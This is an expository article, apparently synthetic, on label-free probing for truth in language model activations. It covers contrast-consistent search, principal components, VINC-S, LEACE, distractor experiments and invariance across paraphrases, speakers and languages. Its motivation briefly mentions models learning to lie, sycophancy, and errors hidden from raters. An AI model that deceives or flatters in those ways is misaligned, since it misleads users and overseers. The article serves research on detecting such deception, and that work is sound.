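# Invariance across prompts, personas and languages as a way to single out truth in language models

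## Looking for truth inside a language model without labels

A large language model is a neural network that absorbs a great deal of information about the world as it learns to predict text, but its output is an unreliable guide to that information. Researchers have therefore tried to read whether a statement is true from the numbers the network computes while processing it. Some want to do this without labels, meaning without a list of statements that people have already marked true or false. Such a search tends to find many features besides truth, which is a weakness of earlier methods. One proposal is to use invariance to tell these features apart. The truth of a proposition doesn't change when somebody rewords it, attributes it to another speaker or translates it, so a feature that tracks truth should give the same reading each time.

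### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often has several thousand entries. A direction is a vector with the same number of entries. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products to get a single score. For example, with only two entries, the activation (3, 1) has a score of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

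A linear probe scores activations along a direction and puts those above a threshold in one class and the rest in the other. If true statements score high and false ones score low, the direction is a truth direction. Given labelled statements, a standard method such as logistic regression will find the direction that best separates the true ones from the false ones.

A common measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. A high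 AUROC shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the model uses the probe's direction.

### Why anyone would want to do without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) traces false output to the training objective. A model that learns to imitate human writing will also imitate common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for keeping users engaged may produce compelling but false text, and one rewarded for answers that look right to human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. In a game such as Diplomacy, where players gain by lying to one another, an agent may learn to lie while still representing internally that it is lying.

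Recent evidence supports the worry about misconceptions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contains claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the model must then classify popular misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that tracks what sounds true will do badly on this test. Performance switched back and forth during pre-training, so further training did not steadily improve the models' ability to distinguish true claims from those that only sound true.

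A probe fitted to labelled statements might track what educated people believe rather than what is true, because people can label only what they know. We could not use the labels to detect the difference on the questions that interest us, where the model knows better than people do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

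A method that avoids labels could be useful without being very accurate. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a probe no more accurate than the model's output or a human judge still adds information, as long as its errors do not coincide with theirs.

### Contrast pairs and contrast-consistent search

Without labels, the search must rely on some other property of truth. Burns and colleagues used a logical one, that a clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its correct answer. For each question, they build a contrast pair by completing the question once with each answer ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"). One of the two texts is true and the other false, and the method does not require knowing which.

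The two texts also differ in their last word, which is not the difference of interest. It is much the same in every pair, so a normalisation step can remove most of it. Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. This removes whatever sets the "Yes" texts apart as a group. The difference between true and false texts remains as long as "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and "No" to others.

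Contrast-consistent search (CCS) then fits a linear probe to the normalised activations. A sigmoid function squeezes the probe's score into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability of being true. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe assigns to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the one it assigns to the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

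- consistency term: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence term: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it would accept a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, and the confidence term is there to penalise that. Three cases show how the terms work together:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
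| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has almost no loss. If the probe instead gives 0.9 and 0.8, it rates both answers as probably true, and both terms of the loss are large.

To answer a question with the finished probe, one averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and picks "Yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with every answer reversed can fit the loss equally well. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one, so they did use labels, but only to choose between the two readings for each test set.

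"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, topic classification and commonsense reasoning. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, wrongly answered questions were placed before the prompt. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper also reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The prefix may therefore have confused the model simply by being unusual, so the result doesn't clearly show that the model "knew better" than its output.

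### The top principal component

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method that doesn't use probabilities. For each pair, it subtracts the normalised activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. The method answers "Yes" for pairs on one side of zero along this direction and "No" for pairs on the other. The rationale is that the two texts in a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, so truth should account for most of what remains after the subtraction. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, slightly below CCS.

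Why should a method that ignores the laws of probability do about as well as one built on them? Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, give a short derivation. Let X and Y be the scores of the two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average to zero, so the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E denotes the average over all pairs. The first two parts are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last part adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the differences will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss as well.

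Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed the CCS terms one at a time, using the model Llama-2-7B. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. They found that the confidence term not only rules out the answer 0.5 but also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term, which is the part of CCS inspired by logic, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which favours prominent features.

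Even on very simple data, the most prominent difference within the pairs may not be truth. Schouten and Bloem read activations at the final full stop of statements about which country a city is in. The top component classified the statements with 51% accuracy, close to guessing, while the second component reached 97%. CCS reached 98% on the same activations, so the two methods are not interchangeable, but both depend on truth being among the most prominent differences within the pairs.

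### Banana and Shed

In December 2023 Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested that dependence by planting a distractor, a feature other than truth for the search to find. They made each contrast pair from an IMDb film review, adding a sentence that said its sentiment was "positive" in one half and "negative" in the other. They then split the reviews at random into two equal groups and appended the word "Banana" to every text in one group and "Shed" to every text in the other. Both halves of a pair received the same word, which had no connection with the review.

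The main experiment used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers took the activation at the last token, which was the appended random word. They ran CCS, the principal-component method and k-means clustering from 50 random starting points each, and scored every classifier separately against the sentiment of the review and the appended word.

On unmodified reviews, all three methods recovered the sentiment well. With the random words added, all three fell to chance, 50%, on sentiment. The principal-component method and k-means instead sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its starting point, and a substantial share of its runs separated the two words perfectly. Logistic regression with labels could still find the sentiment in the activations, but it was no longer the most prominent feature there.

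The result is puzzling at first. A probe that responded to the word alone would give both halves of a pair the same probability, and the consistency term would punish it. Laurito and colleagues describe how a shared word can mislead the probe anyway. Suppose the model has a direction for the *combination* of label and word, with scores like these:

| Appended word | Text labelled "positive" | Text labelled "negative" |
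|---|---|---|
| Banana | high | low |
| Shed | low | high |

Within every pair one text scores high and the other low, so a probe along this direction is consistent and confident. Normalisation does not remove the direction, because half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" texts score high, and the rest score low. The resulting classifier labels every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative. Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary yes-or-no features of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss just as well as truth does.

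The effect varied with the model and the data. On a topic-classification dataset, the most prominent direction in Chinchilla still corresponded to the correct answer and the second to the random word, and the principal-component method performed well. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, although some CCS runs still tracked them. Laurito and colleagues later repeated the film-review experiment on Mistral-7B with other random words. On sentiment, CCS scored 0.53 and the top component 0.51, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression.

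As a partial remedy, they averaged the two activations of each pair, which cancels most of what differs between the halves and keeps what they share, and clustered the pairs by that average. They then normalised each cluster separately, which removed much of the random word's influence and raised accuracy to 0.77 for CCS and 0.81 for the top component. This helps when a distractor splits the data into visible clusters, but it doesn't remove features that differ within pairs in the way truth does.

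Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment was artificial, since real data doesn't end in "Banana", but they got similar results when they planted a fictional character's opinion instead. Distractors also occur in data where nobody has planted them. Schouten and Bloem investigated why CCS did so poorly on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. The most prominent direction separated answers that described something pleasant (a host's guests "were gracious") from those that described something unpleasant (the guests "went hungry"). The second most prominent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

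More recent tests suggest that meaningful distractors do more damage than superficial ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with Llama 3.1. Extra punctuation in solutions to mathematics problems changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five percentage points. But when the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from every unsupervised method except one kind of ensemble matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

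That is a harder problem than "Banana". Anyone who inspects a classifier that sorts reviews by a stray word will see what went wrong, but a classifier that sorts claims by political leaning could be mistaken for one that detects truth, especially on questions that people cannot check themselves. Requiring opposite answers to get opposite readings does not rule out either classifier. A search without labels therefore needs to test for a further property that truth has and these features lack.

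## The invariance argument, premise by premise

In a follow-up to CCS, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to use the fact that paraphrasing a statement doesn't change whether it is true. A logically consistent person should give roughly the same probability to statements with similar meanings. The group built a training objective on this idea, and compares paraphrases to the altered photographs used to train image classifiers, which look different but keep the same correct label. Similar reasoning applies to changes of speaker and language and, with some adjustment, to changes of topic.

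The strategy is to write down relations that a concept satisfies and then search a model for a feature that satisfies them too. Kaarel Hänni, who described this strategy in general terms after the CCS paper appeared, gives an example from physics. Suppose a network has learned to predict how a physical system changes over time. To check whether it has learned the concept of energy, one could look inside it for a quantity that stays constant as the system evolves but is not the same for every state of the world. Similarly, a quantity that represents truth should stay constant as the presentation of a proposition changes but differ between propositions. Hänni expected some convoluted, unintended features to fit any such description, but hoped to exclude them by searching only among features the model has already learned.

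An environment is one setting in which statements appear, such as a template, topic, speaker or language. The argument then has four premises:

1. Changing the environment leaves a proposition's truth value as it was.
2. The model marks truth with a single feature, whose reading stays the same across those environments.
3. Every other candidate feature changes in at least one of them.
4. A search can find the feature that stays fixed.

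If all four hold, the feature that the search finds is truth.

### Three kinds of invariance

"Stays the same" can mean three different things, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

- Reading invariance: the same proposition gets the same score in every environment. If s(q, e) is the score of proposition q in environment e, then s(q, e) = s(q, e′) for any two environments e and e′.
- Direction invariance: a direction fitted in one environment also separates true from false in another.
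- Predictor invariance: the best classifier built on the feature, threshold included, is the same in every environment.

Suppose a probe scores "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Portugal", first in English and then in French. Four possible outcomes show how the three kinds come apart:

| Scores | English (Paris, Madrid) | French (Paris, Madrid) | Reading | Direction | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
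| Identical | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Stretched | 2, −2 | 5, −5 | no | yes | yes |
| Shifted | 2, −2 | 7, 3 | no | yes | no |
| Reversed | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | no | no | no |

With the stretched scores, each proposition's score differs between the languages, but a threshold of zero works in both. With the shifted scores, the true statement still scores higher than the false one, so the AUROC is 1 in both languages, but any threshold that works in English classifies both French statements as true. Subtracting each language's average score would fix this, much as CCS's normalisation does for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The reversed scores carry as much information about truth in French as in English, but a probe fitted in English misclassifies both French statements.

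Reading invariance can also hold without the other two. A feature that gives every statement a score of 1 has perfectly stable readings but doesn't separate true statements from false ones. For a less trivial case, suppose a probe gives the same middling score to some true statements and some false ones. If eight out of ten statements with that score are true in a general-knowledge quiz, but only two out of ten are true in a list of popular misconceptions, the best classifier answers "true" for that score in the quiz and "false" in the list. Each statement would keep its score if it moved between the two sets, but the best threshold changes because the mix of statements does.

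Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed when stable readings do produce a stable predictor. They studied text classifiers whose output changes when it shouldn't, for example when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review. Their definition of invariance is the same as reading invariance, requiring equal outputs for two versions of a text that differ only in the irrelevant factor. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on new data. The share of each label must be the same in both sets of data (the quiz and the list of misconceptions break this condition), and only the accidental association between the label and the irrelevant factor may have shifted. The causal structure must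 also be suitable. One suitable structure is that the label influences the text, as when a researcher decides to write a false statement and then picks a wrong country.

Veitch and colleagues also point out that comparing whole sets of scores is a weaker test than comparing scores item by item. In the table's reversed example, the scores are 2 and −2 in both languages, so the averages and the spread match exactly even though the two propositions have swapped scores. Veitch and colleagues had to compare sets of scores because nobody can observe how a reviewer would have written the same review about a different genre of film. But with short factual statements, a researcher can write both versions and compare their scores directly, provided that they express the same proposition.

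Topics are an exception, because "Paris is in France" has no counterpart in arithmetic whose score we could compare with its own. Experiments that change the topic can therefore only test whether a direction or predictor from one topic also works on another.

### Changes that alter the proposition

Premise 1 applies to propositions, and the same sentence can express different propositions in different settings. If John and Mary each say "I am hungry", they are making claims about different people, so one claim can be true and the other false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry explains this using the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between character and content. The character of "I" is its fixed linguistic meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking". Its content is what it contributes to a particular claim, which varies with the speaker. A good truth feature should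 therefore change its reading when a change of speaker changes whether the sentence is true.

Whether "It is raining" is true depends on the place and time, although the sentence mentions neither. Some philosophers hold that a present-tense sentence expresses a new proposition at each moment, so that "Fred is hungry", said at noon, is the claim that Fred is hungry at noon. One could also say that the sentence expresses a single proposition whose truth value changes during the day. On either view, the remedy is to include the date and place in the statement or to keep them the same across environments.

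Laws raise the same problem over longer periods. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. One question is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US. The answer applies to one country and could change if the law does. Without the words "in the US", a Spanish translation could easily be read as a question about Spain. They considered adapting such questions to each language's culture, but decided against it because the versions would no longer have been parallel.

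Some of their other translations show how meaning can shift even when translators are careful. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for, because some people wrongly believe it is an English acronym. The translators had to add "in English" for the question to make sense. They turned "truthers" into "conspiracy theorists", which is a broader group. Proverbs such as the one about an apple a day mostly had no established equivalent, so they translated them literally. A literal translation keeps the truth value but probably loses the familiarity, so translation can separate the two.

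Outright translation errors seem to be uncommon. In *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), GPT-4 translated TruthfulQA into eight languages. Three native speakers voted on each translation, and the majority accepted 96.4% of them on average. The researchers then corrected the errors by hand. In a dataset without that correction, a probe that tracked truth perfectly might still classify a few items differently from their translations.

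Fiction violates the premise more directly. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but there is no such city. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) label such statements neither true nor false. Adding "In the cartoon" to the front of the Bikini Bottom statement would make it true, so an environment that presents statements as part of a story can change their truth values.

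Attributing a statement to a speaker causes a different confusion. "Bob says that Madrid is in Portugal" may be a true report of a false claim. Premise 1 concerns the claim, since the truth of the report depends on what Bob says. A researcher who reads the activation at the end of the sentence has to consider whether the model is likely to represent the truth of the claim or of the report there.

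Premise 1 still holds for plain statements of fact if names, dates and places are filled in and translations are checked. It fails when the environment is changed carelessly, and the search will then penalise a feature for tracking the truth correctly.

### Does the model keep one reading?

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a fact can stay the same while a model's judgement of it changes. In tests by Calvo Figueras and colleagues, six models trained to follow instructions answered the same questions in five languages. Another model rated an average of 76.5% of the English answers truthful, compared with 55.1% of the Basque ones. Models without instruction training often repeated misconceptions in Basque, such as that cutting an earthworm in half produces two new earthworms.

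Researchers may want to know whether a statement is true or whether the model believes it. Suppose a model accepts the earthworm myth in Basque but not in English. A probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly will give different readings in the two languages. Forcing the readings to agree makes the probe worse at measuring belief, and makes it better at measuring truth only if the agreed reading is correct. Premise 2 therefore assumes that the model's beliefs are consistent.

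Some evidence suggests that capable models give fairly consistent answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie, so it first has to establish what they believe. It looks for beliefs that hold across related questions, and larger models passed its consistency checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats each answer as an imperfect measurement of one hidden belief, which it estimates from all the answers together. Its tests were screening for kidney disease, a game in which players must work out who is hiding their role, and forecasting social science experiments. It concludes that in such settings, hidden beliefs help to predict what highly capable models do. If this picture is right, readings should scatter around a common value, and exact reading invariance is too strict a requirement. But both papers study answers, and consistent answers do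 not show that a single direction in activation space underlies them.

The surrounding text can disrupt this consistency. Dies, Maynard and colleagues placed 100 statements about invented places, medicines or words before a true statement and asked models whether that statement was true. Models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Statements from well-known fiction usually had less effect, which suggests that unfamiliar material is more disruptive than material that is merely untrue.

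Stability also varies by subject. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, took each statement P that a model believed, according to a probe, and put it into sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the model does not reject. They then measured how often P kept enough support to count as believed. Across 12 models, the typical figure was 88% for the locations of cities but 71% for the uses of medicines. "Given x, P" is not quite the same proposition as P, so a perfect score is not the right standard. Still, a probe's reading may be stable across contexts for well-known cities but not for specialist knowledge.

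### Four propositions in four environments

Premise 3 requires every rival to truth to change somewhere. A small example shows what this can achieve and where it falls short. Take four propositions:

- "Paris is in France" is true, and most people believe it.
- "Madrid is in Portugal" is false, and few people believe it.
- "Humans use only 10% of their brains" is false, but many people believe it.
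- "Bananas are berries" is true in the botanical sense, but few people believe it.

Each proposition appears in four environments: on its own, put to a speaker who always tells the truth, put to a contrarian who always asserts the opposite of the truth, and translated into French. The table gives the readings of four features, always in the order Paris, Madrid, brains, bananas. A plus means yes, a minus means no, and a zero means the feature doesn't apply because there is no speaker.

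| Feature | Plain | Truthful speaker | Contrarian speaker | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + | + − − + |
| Commonly believed | + − + − | + − + − | + − + − | + − + − |
| Endorsed by the speaker | 0 0 0 0 | + − − + | − + + − | 0 0 0 0 |
| Written in French | − − − − | − − − − | − − − − | + + + + |

Requiring invariance rules out both the speaker's endorsement and the language. If all the data came from truthful speakers, truth and endorsement would have identical labels, and it would be impossible to distinguish them using the data. This problem is called aliasing. The contrarian removes it by reversing every endorsement while the facts stay the same.

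Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence to each film review giving the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies. The sentence said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Each review appeared with only one opinion. If each had appeared twice, once with each opinion, requiring readings to stay the same across both versions would have ruled out Alice's opinion and kept the sentiment.

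Like truth, "commonly believed" gives each proposition the same answer in all four environments. The two differ on the statements about brains and bananas, but a search without labels can't use that difference, because it has no information about which sorting pattern is correct. There are 16 combinations of a proposition and an environment, so a feature that assigns yes or no to each could follow any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. Requiring the same answers in all four environments leaves 2⁴ = 16, one for each possible way of sorting the four propositions. Invariance therefore removes features that depend on the environment, but it can't distinguish among features that depend only on the proposition.

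So premise 3 is false for these four environments. Making it true would require an environment that changes what people believe but not the facts, such as a text about a town where everybody knows that bananas are berries. Even that might fail, because a feature that represents opinion in the town would change, but one that represents opinion in the world at large might not. Common belief is also only one of several features that may be as stable as truth.

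### Finding the feature that stays fixed

A search for stability alone could return the feature that gives every statement the same score, so it must also require variation between propositions, as in Hänni's energy example. This brings back the weakness of CCS and the principal-component method, which favour whatever varies most. Canavan and colleagues found that adding a feature related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most unsupervised methods by more than ten percentage points, while changing the grammatical tense changed the accuracy of most by less than two. They suggest that sycophancy is the more prominent feature to the model. Requiring invariance would help against such a feature if it changed between environments, but the search would still favour the most prominent of the features that do not change.

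The search might also return a mixture. If two features each keep the same reading in every environment, so does their sum. If we write the table's plus and minus signs as 1 and −1, the values for the four propositions are 1, −1, −1, 1 for truth and 1, −1, 1, −1 for common belief, which add up to 2, −2, 0, 0. This mixture separates Paris from Madrid by a wide margin but gives 0 for brains and bananas, the two statements on which truth and popular opinion disagree. It would look like an excellent truth feature on a dataset of ordinary facts.

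### Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards

If stability cannot pick out truth alone, other requirements might help. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model deserves to be called a belief:

- accuracy: the beliefs decoded from it are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer
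- coherence: they roughly obey the laws of logic or probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and do not change with rewording
- uniformity: the same way of decoding them works across different subjects
- use: the model relies on the representation to produce its output, in the way that a belief guides action

All four are matters of degree. The invariance argument relies on two of them, coherence (which includes stability under rewording) and uniformity (stability across topics).

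Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly so that researchers can apply probes from settled questions to unsettled ones. If a representation works the same way for cities, numbers and the qualities of job applicants, researchers have some reason to trust it on a new subject. A model that used a different code for truth on each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could decode them on an unfamiliar subject. If the same line in activation space carries truth for two subjects but points in opposite directions, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two codes, so it fails their uniformity requirement.

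Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Probes work better at later layers for statements with a more complex logical structure, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts first. A method that could predict the right layer for each statement would be uniform in their sense, even though no single direction at one layer worked for every statement. So a linear probe's failure on a new topic does not prove that the model lacks a uniform representation. They see weak evidence against one, because earlier work found different truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations.

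They think that no standard is sufficient alone. Accuracy isn't enough because, on any dataset that people can label, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In their own earlier work, probes trained without negated sentences were highly accurate on a set of simple facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that a probe which has learned something correlated with truth still shows that the activations carry information about truth. That is a fair defence of probing as a source of evidence, but it doesn't help someone who needs the probe to work where the correlation no longer holds.

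Coherence is easier to test without labels, since we know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even without knowing which. It is also attainable. The probabilities that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad's probes gave to single and conditional statements were rarely exactly coherent, but typical adjustments of only 0.015 to 0.062 would have made them so. However, properties other than truth are coherent too, because a consistent imaginary world obeys the laws of logic as well as the real one does. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true at world w", meaning true in some particular possible world.

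Testing for use requires an experiment on the model itself. Suppose it is raining and a user who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on the representation. But beliefs affect output only in combination with whatever else drives the model. A system that tries to inform people and one that tries to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, yet their outputs would be quite different. It is therefore hard to say in advance what effect an intervention should have.

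Combining the standards rules out more alternatives to truth than any one of them does, but common belief remains a plausible alternative. It is accurate on ordinary facts, fairly coherent and available for every subject, and using it would help a model predict human writing. The clearest way to distinguish it from truth is to measure accuracy on statements like those about brains and bananas, where popular opinion is wrong and experts know the answer. This test requires labels, so it can't be applied to questions that nobody can label.

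## Agreement across paraphrases as a training objective

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere made stability under rewording a quantity that a search can maximise. Their method, VINC-S, extends the top-principal-component method to data in which every statement appears in several wordings. It is named for the quantities it combines: variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

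### Clusters of paraphrases

A cluster holds k paraphrases of one proposition, for example "Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris lies in France", along with their k negations. With contrast pairs, the negations are the same texts with the opposite answer. VINC-S averages the activations of the k affirmative texts to get the cluster's positive centroid, and those of the k negations to get its negative centroid. Averaging keeps what the paraphrases have in common and dilutes whatever is peculiar to one wording.

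More recent work suggests that adding prompt wordings can help more than adding statements. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions fitted with the same wording on different halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity was only 0.37 when the wordings differed. Averaging over more wordings made comparisons between models much more reliable, while averaging over more test items barely helped. Noël did not test truth directions, but researchers often build those in the same way, by subtracting one average activation from another.

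### The four terms

Let w be a candidate direction, scaled to length one. VINC-S scores the activations along w and computes four terms:

- variance: how much the centroids' scores vary from one proposition to another, calculated separately for the positive and negative centroids and then added
- negative covariance: minus twice the covariance between the positive and negative centroids' scores, which is large when propositions with high scores have negations with low scores
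- invariance: minus the average variance of the scores within a cluster, which is zero if all paraphrases of a proposition score the same and negative otherwise
- supervision: the variance between the average score of statements labelled true and that of statements labelled false, for use when some trusted labels exist

The researcher chooses a weight for each term: α for variance, γ for negative covariance, β for invariance and σ for supervision. The best direction maximizes the weighted sum.

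The first two terms come from the older method. Setting α and γ to 1 and the other weights to 0 gives the variance of the difference between the two halves of a pair, which the top-principal-component method maximises. VINC-S applies this to centroids instead of single texts and lets the researcher weight variance and negation consistency separately.

### Why the solution is an eigenvector

A score is a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with the entries of w as the weights. Variances and covariances multiply one score by another, so every part of the total contains a product of two entries of w. Expressions of this kind are called quadratic forms, and they can always be written as wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric table of numbers (a matrix) calculated from the data. The matrices of the four terms simply add up:

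A = αA_variance + βA_invariance + γA_negative covariance + σA_supervision

Doubling w would quadruple the total without changing the direction, which is why w must have length one. To find the maximum under that constraint, one sets the derivative of wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero, which gives

Aw = λw.

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of A, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the total for such a direction is λ, because wᵀw is 1. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, also called the leading eigenvector.

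This makes VINC-S easier to run than CCS, whose result depends on a random starting point. Mallen and colleagues ran CCS ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss. VINC-S needs only one calculation, and a researcher can update the matrix as new data arrive without storing all the activations. But w and −w have the same total, so, as with CCS, something else must determine which of the two points towards "true". EleutherAI used labelled examples to decide.

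### Erasing the paraphrase's identity

EleutherAI also uses LEACE ("least-squares concept erasure") to remove information from the activations about which half of the contrast pair a text is and which paraphrase it uses. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can predict a label no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of that label.

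Equal averages are enough because loss functions such as the one used in logistic regression are convex (bowl-shaped). This means that replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear classifier's expected loss. If all the class averages are equal, the replacement makes all the activations identical, and the classifier must give the same output for each. No linear classifier can therefore beat the best constant guess.

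LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, isolates the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With μ as the average activation, W as the rescaling, W⁺ as its reverse and P as the projection that isolates the correlated part, the formula is

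r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

If a dataset uses ten templates, this removes at most nine dimensions out of several thousand. A template that shifts every activation by the same amount no longer affects the scores. The invariance term is then needed only for wording changes that affect some statements differently from others.

After finding a direction, EleutherAI takes the difference between the scores of a pair's two halves and averages it over all the paraphrases. EleutherAI reports that this averaging has a large effect on performance. Every probe in the comparison is averaged in the same way, so the results show whether the invariance term finds a better direction, not how much the averaging helps.

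### What the invariance term can change

A small example shows when the invariance term helps. Suppose a model has three features along perpendicular directions, with unrelated scores. One is truth, another is common belief, and the third is sentence length, which varies between paraphrases but also between propositions, because some take more words to state. To keep the arithmetic simple, use only the variance term, with a weight of 1, and the invariance term, with a weight of β. The total for each feature is its variance between propositions minus β times its variance between paraphrases:

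| Feature | Variance between propositions | Variance between paraphrases | Total, β = 0 | Total, β = 0.2 | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Sentence length | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Commonly believed | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

Without the invariance term, the search finds sentence length. Truth scores higher than sentence length when 1.0 − 0.1β is greater than 1.5 − 2.0β, or once β exceeds 0.5/1.9, about 0.26. But common belief scores higher than sentence length once β exceeds about 0.16, and it scores 0.2 higher than truth at every β. Raising β therefore moves the search from sentence length to common belief, and no value of β makes it find truth.

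The total for sentence length is negative at β = 1. At β = 2, the totals are 0.8 for truth, 1.0 for common belief and −2.5 for sentence length, so a program that returns the eigenvalue furthest from zero would pick sentence length, the direction most sensitive to wording. EleutherAI points out that the program should return the most positive eigenvalue instead.

On ordinary facts, truth and common belief would be correlated. If their scores have a covariance of 0.8 across propositions, the leading eigenvector is a mixture with a weight of 0.66 on truth and 0.75 on common belief. Raising β does not change the mixture, because it lowers both features' totals by the same amount.

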